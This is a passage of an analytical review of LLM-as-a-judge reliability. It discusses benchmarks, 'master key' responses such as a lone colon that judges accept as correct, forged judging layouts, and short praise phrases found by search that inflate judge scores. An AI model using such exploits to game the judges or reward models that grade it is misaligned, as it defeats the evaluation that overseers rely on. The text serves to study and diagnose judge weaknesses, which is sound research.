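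The most striking result is in the last row, where the judge chose the answer to the wrong instruction 82% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell which answer followed the instruction, and was unaffected by polish, would do so about 50% of the time, so something about those answers must have led this judge to prefer them. The obvious explanation is that it scored surface features such as polish.

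However, the researchers selected the adversarial pairs for difficulty. They tried each candidate pair on judges built on ChatGPT and dropped it if most of the verdicts were right. Any judge that favours the same kinds of answers will therefore look worse than chance on the remaining pairs, even if it would do reasonably well on a fresh sample of neighbouring instructions. On the ordinary pairs, the same reward model was right 68% of the time.

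GPT-4's errors had a partly different cause. Its plain prompt was to pick the better output, and people also disagree about whether "better" includes an engaging style. Adding a few rules, including one to prioritize whether the output honestly carries out the instruction, raised its accuracy on adversarial pairs by almost eight points. So GPT-4 could often identify which answer followed the instruction but hadn't given that enough weight. When it was also asked to reason in writing, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning often favored the polished answer even more.

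Small judges still get many of these pairs wrong. *VERA* (2026), which presents a method for periodically updating a judge, reports adversarial accuracy of 65.0% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 70.2% for one with 14 billion. The best rival training methods reached 59.6% and 57.1%. All four figures are below GPT-4's accuracy with a plain prompt in 2023.

For the strongest models, LLMBar is becoming too easy, according to Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*. Researchers have therefore built harder tests.

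### Newer judges on harder tests

Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions, each with several requirements, and about seven responses per instruction. People or checking programs decided which requirements each response met. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

All the responses to an instruction came from the same model, and annotators removed pairs that differed a lot in style. In LLMBar, polish can mislead a judge. That is less likely here, so a judge that fails has probably not detected the broken requirement.

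The table gives Kendall's correlation between the judges' rankings and the correct ones when the judges had a checklist of the requirements. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right.

| Judge | Ranking | F1, met requirements | F1, broken requirements |
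|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.181 | 0.840 | 0.251 |

Nearly every judge looks good in the middle column, but so would a judge that always says yes. The responses met 74.6% of the requirements, so such a judge would find every one of them and be right 74.6% of the time. Its F1 for met requirements would be about

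$$\frac{2 \times 0.746 \times 1}{0.746 + 1} \approx 0.85$$

and for broken requirements it would be 0. (This pools all the requirements, while the published scores are averages over examples, so the comparison is approximate.) Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that accepted so many colons, does no better than this on met requirements. It does find some of the broken ones, so it isn't simply saying yes.

Gemini 3 Pro comes fairly close to people on both F1 scores. People also find broken requirements harder to judge, partly because they are rarer and partly because requirements about style or social context leave room for disagreement. But the gap is wider when a judge has to rank several similar responses, because small errors add up.

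Dedicated reward models did far worse. Wen and colleagues asked them only to score whole responses, since they aren't built to work through a checklist. The best reached a correlation of 0.133, compared with 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash on the same task. The responses were so alike that a preference for surface markers can't fully explain the low correlation. These reward models seem to have low construct sensitivity, at least for the kind of detailed requirement in this test.

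*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measures judges' correctness and stability together. One of its instructions asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response is grammatical and has exactly two sentences, but it contains the phrase "a lone tree", so a judge has to pass it on the first two requirements and fail it on the third. To test invariance, the benchmark also includes responses reworded or rearranged in ways that leave every correct label unchanged.

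The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more accurate judges were not always more stable, and letting judges reason made them more accurate but not consistently more stable. We would expect this if $S$ and $R$ are separate properties. Judges with good overall scores could still miss requirements that a response had broken or only partly met. In this set, 555 of the 653 correct labels are "yes", so a judge that always said yes would be 85% accurate.

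Balanced accuracy avoids that problem by averaging a judge's accuracy on met requirements with its accuracy on broken ones, so a judge that always says yes gets 50%. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 1,452 hard cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and GPT-4o 56.0%, barely better than always saying yes. GPT-5.1 reached 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

These numbers exaggerate how often judges fail in normal use, because the hard cases are ones on which four strong judges had disagreed twice. The ranking also favours o3, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 supplied the correct labels after reading the four judges' reasons, and Pan and colleagues kept only cases on which the two agreed. When people checked a sample of 160 labels from the whole benchmark, they agreed with 85%, so some of the verdicts counted as errors may be correct.

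In Wen and colleagues' test, three judges had higher ranking correlations when they checked each requirement on a list than when they had to say which of two responses was better overall. Llama-3.3-70B's correlation fell from 0.238 with the list to 0.054 without it, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.395 to 0.288, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.572 to 0.513. Some of the drop may come from the change to pairwise comparison. But the results also suggest that weaker judges can often check a requirement once somebody has pointed it out, and lose much of their sensitivity when they have to work out from the instruction what to check.

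## What separates a wrong concept from ordinary adversarial fragility?

A single successful attack on a judge is consistent with two explanations. The judge may apply roughly the right standard and fail on an unusual input that someone searched for. Or it may always apply a different standard, and the attack is just the first input where the difference shows.

A judge's concept, as defined earlier, is the rule that best balances brevity and accuracy. This definition suggests that errors reflect a wrong concept when a short description covers them and predicts new ones, because that description then belongs in the rule. Errors that have nothing in common are better treated as exceptions to the rule, and so as ordinary adversarial fragility.

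### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The idea of fragility comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the classifier mislabels it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that earlier researchers tended to treat these errors as aberrations, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the huge number of dimensions in an image. If that were right, researchers could hope to remove the errors without changing what the classifier had learned about dogs and cats.

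Ilyas and colleagues offer a different explanation. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. Let $u$ be an image, $t$ its true label (+1 or −1), and $f$ a feature that assigns a number to each image. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[t \cdot f(u)] > 0$$

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed small change $\delta$ to each image:

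$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; t \cdot f(u + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

To show that such features exist, the researchers altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier gave it a chosen label, then relabelled the image to match. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. The researchers trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary images with the right labels.

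On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time when the researchers had chosen the training labels at random, and 43.7% of the time when they had used a single wrong label for each class. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is the more convincing result, because a classifier that learned the visible features in that set would consistently choose the wrong class. The new classifier must have learned from the invisible changes, which must therefore contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

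This challenges the distinction between fragility and a wrong concept. If fragile features really do predict the label, a classifier that uses them has learned a different concept of "cat" from the one people have learned, and it includes patterns that no person would count.

The challenge has limits. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who built examples from which a new classifier can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns entangled with the visible ones, so the classifier's concept may be closer to ours than the altered images suggest.

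For a judge, a feature is useful if it predicts correctness on natural outputs, and fragile if someone can fake it. Length is useful wherever longer answers are slightly better on average, and fragile because padding can fake it. A lone colon doesn't seem useful in this sense, because models hardly ever answer with one, so ordinary data can't show a link between colons and correctness.

But the useful feature may instead be whether the judge's own answer matches the reference. Problems the judge can solve are usually easy, so the other model probably solved them too. This feature should therefore predict correctness on ordinary answers, and it doesn't change when someone replaces the answer with a colon. If the master keys work this way, they exploit a real regularity. Nobody seems to have measured how well the feature predicts correctness.

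The relabelling experiment could also be adapted to judges. Researchers would train a new judge only on exploits and the verdicts they received, then test it on ordinary answers. If it graded them better than chance, the exploits must contain something useful for ordinary grading. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

### Shortcuts and competence

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. The stars in its training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Shape, position and the number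 of white pixels all predicted the label perfectly in training, so only pictures that broke the pattern could show which one the network used. Rules A and B for grading answers also agree on inputs that fit the usual pattern, and the colon is the input that breaks it.

Geirhos and colleagues see an adversarial attack as a test on the worst possible inputs for a particular model, and take success as a sign that something like a shortcut may be involved. They also say a good test must have a well-defined right answer. White noise doesn't meet this requirement if the classifier has to name an object in it, but a colon given to a judge does, because the judge can reply NO.

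They recommend not crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain its results, a rule adapted from Morgan's Canon in animal psychology. Their example is a group of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint.

The distinction between competence and performance, which Chomsky made famous in linguistics, suggests that a judge may have the right concept and still fail under attack. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* describes competence as what someone can do under good conditions, and performance as what they actually do when other factors interfere. For example, a person whose view of a page is blocked still knows how to read. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines,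 and argued that a machine's score may not reflect its competence because people and machines receive the task in different ways.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of the master keys on arithmetic problems, but none of them once the question was removed. Because the question is a normal part of a judge's input, it is a weak defense to say that the model can tell a colon from a number and that the question interfered with its performance. If every condition under which a judge fails counts as interference, no failure can ever count against its competence. The distinction between competence and performance is only useful if somebody decides what the good conditions are before running the test, and for a judge they should include its ordinary prompt.

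### "Correct", or "correct or colon-like"?

Philosophers call a version of this puzzle the disjunction problem. Causal theories of mental content say, roughly, that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause the thought "horse", but so does a cow on a dark night. The symbol would then mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and someone who sees the cow and thinks "horse" has made no mistake. The theory therefore has trouble explaining how anyone could be wrong.

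Some judges give the verdict YES to both correct answers and lone colons. We can describe such a judge as misapplying the concept "correct" to the colon, or as rightly applying the concept "correct or colon-like". Both descriptions fit the same verdicts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces one answer to Jerry Fodor, who proposed it in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990. He held that errors depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Cows on dark nights can cause "horse", but they would stop doing so if horses no longer caused it. Horses would still cause "horse" even if cows never did, so "horse" is a mistake when a cow causes it.

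Applied to a judge, this test has two parts. The first is whether the judge can stop accepting colons while still accepting correct answers. It can, since Zhao and colleagues trained one that does. The second is whether the judge would stop accepting colons if it could no longer check whether two answers match. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the result would depend on why the judge accepts colons. A self-solving judge needs the check to accept them, so it would stop, and on Fodor's account it misapplies "correct". A judge that outputs YES whenever nothing looks wrong would continue, and "correct or colon-like" is then a fairer description. The two descriptions can therefore lead to different predictions.

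On Fred Dretske's account, a state means whatever it acquired the function of indicating while the system was learning. A judge's YES would then mean whatever training reinforced it for indicating. But if the training data contained no empty answers, training reinforced "correct" and "correct or colon-like" equally, so we still can't tell which of the two YES means.

Philosophers haven't settled the matter. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that neither Fodor's theory nor Dretske's allows for error. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that some philosophers at Rutgers think nobody ever solved the disjunction problem, though its author believes that these theories made real progress.

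### What makes a verdict an error?

The people who build and use judges can say what they want YES to mean, even if a judge's causal history doesn't determine its meaning. They can use at least three standards, which sometimes conflict.

The purpose of training is clear for a specialised judge such as General-Verifier, whose developers built it to check answers. It is a much weaker guide to how a general-purpose model should behave when prompted to act as a judge. That model learned to continue text and then to give helpful replies, and neither aim determines how it should grade a colon submitted as a solution.

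Zhao and colleagues instructed the judge to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, so accepting a master key such as a single colon is an error. The null model's win is also an error, because the real instruction was still in the prompt and the response didn't follow it. But when the judge only has to pick the "better" answer, we can't tell from the prompt whether a preference for length is a mistake, because the prompt doesn't specify whether extra detail makes an answer better.

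The user's intention can settle that, but the answer depends on the user. If a developer wants to predict votes on Chatbot Arena, and visitors there prefer longer answers, the judge should score longer answers higher. A developer who wants the most useful answer may want the opposite. Both developers would count the judge's response to the colon as an error.

So all the standards that apply to the colon agree, and the dispute about length is partly about the judge's purpose. But none of these standards explains why a judge made an error, and we need to know that to tell a wrong concept from fragility.

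### Short phrases that raise the score

Another attack looks like the classic case of fragility. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) left the answer in place and added up to four words at the end, whereas the null model and the master keys replace the answer. They chose the words by automatic search using one small judge, FlanT5-XL, then tried the same words on three other judges. The texts were machine-written news summaries and replies in a conversation. The table gives the average score for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after adding four words.

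| Judge | Summaries | Conversation replies |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL, used in the search | 3.73 → 4.74 | 2.93 → 4.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 → 4.44 | 2.32 → 3.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | 2.57 → 2.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 → 1.83 | 1.57 → 1.61 |

With FlanT5-XL, the phrase moved almost any summary to the top of the 16 written for the same article. The effect on other judges was mixed, although the paper's abstract says that unseen models predict maximum scores whatever the text. GPT-3.5 gave lower scores when the four words were added, as a person might if a summary ended in a string of odd adjectives. Its scores were also erratic, since the first three words raised its average for conversation replies from 2.57 to 3.61 and the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Mistral's scores for overall quality hardly changed, but its scores for how well a reply continued the conversation rose from 2.01 to 3.27.

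The meaning of the attack words suggests something more systematic than fragility, even though four words that work on one judge can backfire on another. Most of them are rare words of praise, such as "impeccable", and they often fit the criterion being judged. The phrase for factual consistency, for example, is made of words for agreement and the absence of contradiction. A search that exploited arbitrary weak points would be unlikely to find such words.

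There are at least two explanations. FlanT5-XL may raise the score of any text that contains praise, which is surface scoring. Or it may misread the praise as the start of the evaluation, because the form for the score comes directly after the text being graded. Putting the praise at the start of the text could help distinguish the two, but Raina and colleagues only added it at the end.

Adversarial fragility also requires that the judge tracked the construct in the first place, and it's doubtful that FlanT5-XL did. When it scored summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.25. When it compared summaries in pairs, the correlation was 0.55, and the best four-word phrase the search found raised the average chance of winning from 50% to just 51.3%. For conversation replies, scoring was far easier to attack than comparison even though the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.36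 and 0.39, so those results don't support the idea that better judges are harder to fool.

Raina and colleagues suggested that comparison is safer because the judge sees each pair in both orders, so the phrase has to push the verdict in opposite directions. When they tested this by always putting the altered text in the same position, the judge was only slightly easier to fool, if at all, so most of the added safety must have some other cause. Perhaps a real rival text gives the judge something to measure the praise against. That would also fit the null-model study, in which self-praise achieved almost nothing against a real answer.

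UniEval, which its developers had fine-tuned to assess summaries, held up better. Even after a search aimed directly at it, its scores for overall quality and coherence fell, and only its fluency scores rose, and only slightly. The search found words unrelated to quality, such as "ashore".

### Six tests

The tests below can help to tell a wrong concept from fragility. None is decisive by itself.

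1. Is the exploit ordinary text? If natural outputs already contain the feature, it affects ordinary verdicts too, and the problem is more than an isolated failure. The reverse doesn't hold. A judge that follows Rule B has the wrong standard on every input, but only an unusual response reveals it. "Ordinary" is also a matter of degree. Raina and colleagues tried to detect their phrases by how surprising a language model found the text, and reached F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82. Half of the texts were altered, so flagging every text would already have given 0.67.

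2. Does it work across tasks? An exploit that succeeds on arithmetic, history and essays is more likely to reflect a general rule than one that works on a single question. But breadth doesn't reveal which rule. A forged form can work on every instruction because the judge misreads the form every time. Success on other judges is weak evidence for the same reason. Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred more often to classifiers that learned similar fragile features, so transfer may only show that two judges share a weakness.

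3. Does it generalise by meaning? If paraphrases work as well as the original, the judge is probably reacting to what the words mean. If changing one character ruins the exploit, fragility is more likely. Paraphrases often share words with the original, though, so a good test needs some that don't. And the test is no use for features without a meaning, such as layout.

4. Does a changed prompt remove it? If so, the model can grade such inputs correctly, and the fault lies partly in how it received the task. This is the test most relevant to competence. It can't show that the original judge had the right concept, because a judge is a model together with its prompt, and the users got their verdicts from the original combination. A new prompt may also make the judge stricter about everything, so the test has to include correct answers.

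5. Would a person make the same error? If people also mark longer answers too generously, a judge that does the same may have learned human standards accurately, including their faults. If no person would accept the response, the judge is doing something that people don't do, but this could still be a reading error. The test has to ask people for their own verdict. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels computers would give to most of the adversarial images. Predicting a machine's error isn't the same as making it.

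6. Does optimisation find it unaided? An exploit matters more in practice if a model in training can stumble on it without an attacker's help. Ease of discovery also suggests that the weak region is large. But a powerful search can find isolated failures as well, which is how researchers make adversarial images, so the result means little unless they report how hard the search had to work.

The table applies the tests to four cases. Some entries have little evidence behind them, and the ones about people are based mostly on common sense, because hardly anyone has asked human graders to mark these responses.

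| Test | Null model | Master keys | Preference for length | Short praise phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text? | No, it imitates the judging form | Ordinary characters and words, but very rare as a whole answer | Yes | No, mostly strings of rare words |
| Across tasks? | Across instructions, with a different text for each benchmark | Yes, at very uneven rates | Probably, but recent tests find little effect | Across texts, with a different phrase for each criterion |
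| By meaning? | No, it depends on layout | Partly for GPT-4o's phrases, not for punctuation | Doesn't apply | Partly, since the words suit the criterion |
| Removed by a changed prompt? | Partly, with a reminder about the real instruction | Almost, on maths, when the question is left out | Unclear | Mostly, when the judge compares texts instead of scoring them |
| Same error by a person? | Very unlikely | No | Plausible | Very unlikely |
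| Found unaided? | Search failed without the forged layout | Yes | Likely, since writing more is easy | Yes, on one small judge |
| Best-supported diagnosis | Misreading | Wrong comparison on maths, unclear elsewhere | Weak surface scoring | Surface scoring or misreading in FlanT5-XL, closer to fragility in GPT-3.5 |

The null model looks least like a case of a wrong standard, because its success probably came from misreading.

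Master keys are the strongest case for a construct failure because the errors they cause are too regular to be a list of exceptions. They work across thousands of problems, and one short description covers most of the errors on maths: when the response contains no answer, the judge uses something other than the response. This description also makes predictions that researchers could check.

Of the four, a preference for length passes the first test most clearly, though it is the least dramatic. To the extent that this preference exists, it is part of the judge's normal standard, and it may be part of people's too. A small, systematic bias on ordinary answers can be better evidence about a judge's concept than a dramatic failure on a strange one.

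The same four words of praise exploit something fairly systematic in FlanT5-XL but have the opposite effect on GPT-3.5. It therefore makes little sense to call the attack evidence of fragility or of a wrong concept without specifying the judge.

### Robust classifiers that still disagree with people

If fragility were the only problem, a model that resists attacks should have roughly the right concept. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with image classifiers trained to resist small changes.

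Researchers took four of the most robust classifiers and searched for images to which two of them gave different labels with high confidence. For example, one might label an image a lion and the other a race car. The search used an image generator, so the results contained object-like shapes instead of noise. Sixty people then each looked at some of the 1,008 images and chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each image.

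Each classifier agreed with people at chance level, between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, on the images made to target it. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people chose the same label, the classifiers' agreement with them stayed near 50%.

The chance-level scores on the targeted images can't by themselves separate a wrong concept from fragility. On every image, two classifiers gave different labels and people could choose only between those two, so each choice agreed with exactly one classifier. The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%. An individual classifier could still have done well, and in a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that matched people's judgments reached 85.5% to 87.9%. So the experiment shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than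 the others. But four classifiers that were nearly always right, each with a few rare faults, would also have scored about 50%, because the search would have found those faults.

Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Nobody had searched for these classifiers' weak points, so isolated faults are unlikely to explain the gap unless robust classifiers share many of the same faults. If they do, the faults are common enough to count as a difference in what the classifiers have learned. But the images were unusual, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

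The more robust classifiers among the 17 were not noticeably closer to people. With so few models, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but a strong one should have been visible.

### Why robustness and the right concept come apart

These classifiers had learned to keep the same label when each colour value in a photograph changed by at most 4 steps out of 255. That directly fixes their behaviour only in a small region around each training photograph. Between those regions, a lion might gradually change into something else, and people still have clear opinions about what they see. A classifier can therefore meet the requirement and still draw its boundaries in the wrong places.

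For a judge, the corresponding requirement is that $J(x, y')$ equals $J(x, y)$ whenever the response $y'$ is close to $y$. This compares the judge's verdicts with each other, not with the truth, so a judge that always outputs yes meets it, as does one that counts paragraphs if the small changes don't change the count. A judge can also fail the requirement even though it checks task fulfilment properly on every text it reads correctly, because it may misidentify where the submission ends.

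Text has no good equivalent of changing a pixel's colour by a few steps. Even a one-word edit can change the construct, a difficulty that images mostly avoid. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "excessive invariance" for a model ignoring differences that should matter, and a judge that learned to ignore every one-word edit would have this fault. The judges in Chen and colleagues' experiment already missed most of the overclaims, and training them to be more stable under small changes could have made them miss more.

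## Can a judge agree with human raters and still have learned the wrong concept?

Yes, and it can happen in two ways. Agreement is an average over a sample of answers, so a judge can have high agreement and still be wrong about answers that such samples almost never contain. Even on the answers they do contain, a judge can sometimes match the human labels by following a different rule from the raters'.

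### What an average leaves open

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of natural outputs belongs to some unusual type, such as empty answers. The judge's overall agreement with people is then

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)\,A_{\text{usual}} + \varepsilon\,A_{\text{unusual}}$$

A judge that is wrong about every unusual answer loses only $\varepsilon$ compared with one that is right about all of them.

For example, suppose 1 in 1,000 natural outputs is empty and a judge accepts 66.8% of the empty ones, which is Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for the ten master keys. Its agreement with human raters is about 0.07 percentage points (0.001 × 0.668) lower than that of an otherwise identical judge that rejects every empty output. If researchers check 500 answers, there is about a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) that none of them is empty.

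Even a sample that contains an empty answer may not expose the error, because the judge correctly rejects a third of them. The check has about a 28% chance of including even one such error. One error in 500 lowers agreement by 0.2 points, while chance alone typically moves a measured agreement of 94% by about one point. Detecting a drop of 0.07 points in agreement would take roughly 500,000 labelled answers. It would be much easier to give the judge 100 empty answers and count how many it accepts. Nobody would have to label them, because an empty answer is always wrong.

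A judge that agrees with people on 94% of answers could be wrong about every answer of a type that makes up 5% of the sample. Researchers would notice this only if they looked at what the errors had in common.

For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 ordinary-looking short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu deliberately left out some claims, often substituting a different sentence on the same topic, and so knew the correct verdict on every claim. For the 180 answers with readable verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 95.3% of the claims correctly, and its total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals. But two patterns in its errors can't be seen in those overall figures. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors were wrongly accepted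 claims. And 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

Those figures also depend on which answers are in the set. On an earlier, easier version, scores from judges in the same family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct totals.

Because of the same dependence, a reliability statistic can reflect the answers more than the judge. Zhu examines KR-20, which psychologists use to measure how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it. It is appealing for evaluating judges because it doesn't require correct labels. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. When Zhu ran a simulation that kept the judge's error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

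### Many rules with the same score

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. These models may behave very differently on data from elsewhere, and arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, can determine which one the procedure produces. The researchers found this problem in every application they tested, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

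Rules A and B for grading answers are a small example, since ordinary responses give no reason to prefer one to the other.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the data favor the wrong rule. As an example of the familiar fault, they cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in those images, so using it made the model more accurate on them. Models trained in the same way on such data should all fail in the same way, whereas under underspecification they should fail in different ways, because the data didn't determine what they would do.

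The researchers recommend testing the required behaviour directly. One can compare subgroups of the data, use data from another source, or change an input in one controlled way and check whether the output responds as it should. Tests of invariance and construct sensitivity use this last method.

### Eight judges compared

If agreement with people showed that a judge had the right concept, judges with higher agreement should accept fewer master keys. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement and master key acceptance for eight judges. They also tested the judges on VerifyBench-Hard, a set of difficult grading cases with human labels.

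| Judge | Kappa with people, 500 answers | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | Average false positive rate on master keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 84.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 77.1% | 80.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 67.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 80.2% | 12.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.73 | 61.3% | 76.9% |
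| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 50.2% | 9.7% |

Kappa barely predicts the last column. The rank correlation between agreement with people and resistance to master keys is about 0.1. Omni-Judge and LLaMA3-70B have the same kappa, but LLaMA3-70B accepts more than five times as many master keys. The top three kappas are too close to rank, because a kappa near 0.9 from 500 answers has an uncertainty of about ±0.04. Yet those three judges accept 1.1%, 14.6% and 66.8% of the master keys.

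Testing judges on harder questions helps a little in predicting which ones master keys will fool. Among the five general-purpose models, the two with the highest accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, also have the lowest false positive rates. But General-Verifier is right on only half of the hard cases and still rejects most master keys, so even a hard test needs to include empty answers.

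The human labels were probably good. The five researchers who graded the answers all had PhD-level training in computer science or statistics, and they could use search engines but not language models. They weren't independent of the study, but grading against a reference answer leaves much less room for personal taste than choosing the better of two essays.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote all 500 of the graded responses, using a prompt that told it to explain its reasoning and then write "Therefore, the answer is" before its final answer. A response that followed this prompt always stated an answer, so the check was very unlikely to show what a judge does when there isn't one.

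Multi-sub RM is the most informative row. It is Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 verdicts that Qwen2.5-72B had given on another model's answers. It agreed with people about as well as the larger model did, but its false positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 66.8% for the larger model. It had learned to reproduce the larger model's verdicts on those answers without learning to accept empty ones. We would expect this if a judge's verdicts on ordinary answers don't determine how it treats empty ones.

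Other explanations are possible. The two judges used different prompts, and Multi-sub RM's prompt describes the solution as incomplete, showing only the final step. Multi-sub RM's training answers also came from a model not trained to follow instructions, so some may have been unfinished and rejected by the teacher. If so, the training data did include some relevant examples.

### Labels that surface form can predict

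Sampling more answers won't help if the human labels themselves fit the wrong rule. Chen and colleagues propose a measure of this risk, which they call validation power:

$$VP = a_{\text{hum}} - a_{\text{imp}}$$

Here $a_{\text{hum}}$ is how well people can agree with the labels, and $a_{\text{imp}}$ is how well the best of several deliberately limited predictors does. One of these predictors uses only length, and another uses punctuation, formatting, counts of hedging words and short sequences of characters. If the best one matches the labels as well as people do, $VP$ is zero, and a judge's high agreement with those labels is no evidence that its verdicts depend on the content.

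The researchers trained limited predictors on part of each public test set and tested them on the rest. In the paired version, the predictor had to pick the answer labeled as better, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last two columns show agreement corrected for chance, first for pairs and then for single answers.

| Test set | Where the labels come from | Accuracy on pairs | Corrected, pairs | Corrected, single answers |
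|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |

Among benchmarks built from pairs, RM-Bench controls best for style because it includes every answer in three styles and compares answers across styles. Controlling for length alone worked less well in RewardBench, which tried to keep the preferred answers from being longer than the rejected ones. A rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of that benchmark's pairs.

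Chen and colleagues stress that these sets look safe when answers are considered one at a time but much worse when they are considered in pairs. Most of that contrast comes from comparing a figure corrected for chance with a raw percentage. On the same scale, MT-Bench rises only from 0.300 for single answers to 0.348 for pairs, and RewardBench and RM-Bench become less predictable in pairs.

The audit's conclusion that high agreement is not evidence of valid evaluation goes too far for MT-Bench. The audit reports no human ceiling for these sets, but Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, and that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often. A judge that used only these surface features would have reached about 67%. That gives a validation power of about 13 points, and GPT-4 seems to have gained most of them. The comparison is rough because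 the two studies may not have used exactly the same votes.

The audit also covers a set that some of the same researchers had built earlier, in which the labels depended entirely on how each answer had been generated. The limited predictor was right on 99.6% of the pairs, so a judge could agree with nearly all of the labels without assessing the property they were supposed to measure.

### Did the raters prefer longer answers?

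The MT-Bench result has at least three explanations. First, MT-Bench may be a flawed test set in which the better answers look different for reasons unrelated to their quality. Its pairs come from models of very different strength, so a predictor that detects the stronger model's style would often pick the winner. Second, longer and better organised answers may have been more helpful, in which case form predicts quality. Third, people may like length and formatting for their own sake.

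Only the last of these would mean that the raters themselves used surface markers. A judge that copied the raters would then have learned their concept correctly. But if its developers wanted to measure helpfulness rather than popularity, the judge and the raters would share the same error, and comparing the two could not reveal it.

Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the problem is their account of test sets or a human preference for length. The edit study by Xu and colleagues provides some evidence against a strong preference for length alone. When graduate students compared original answers with edited versions of the same content, their average ratings were very close to "equally good". However, the differences in length were fairly small, and the MT-Bench voters, also mostly graduate students, chose between two different answers instead of two versions of one. To settle the question,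 similar raters would have to compare versions of the same content that differ much more in length.

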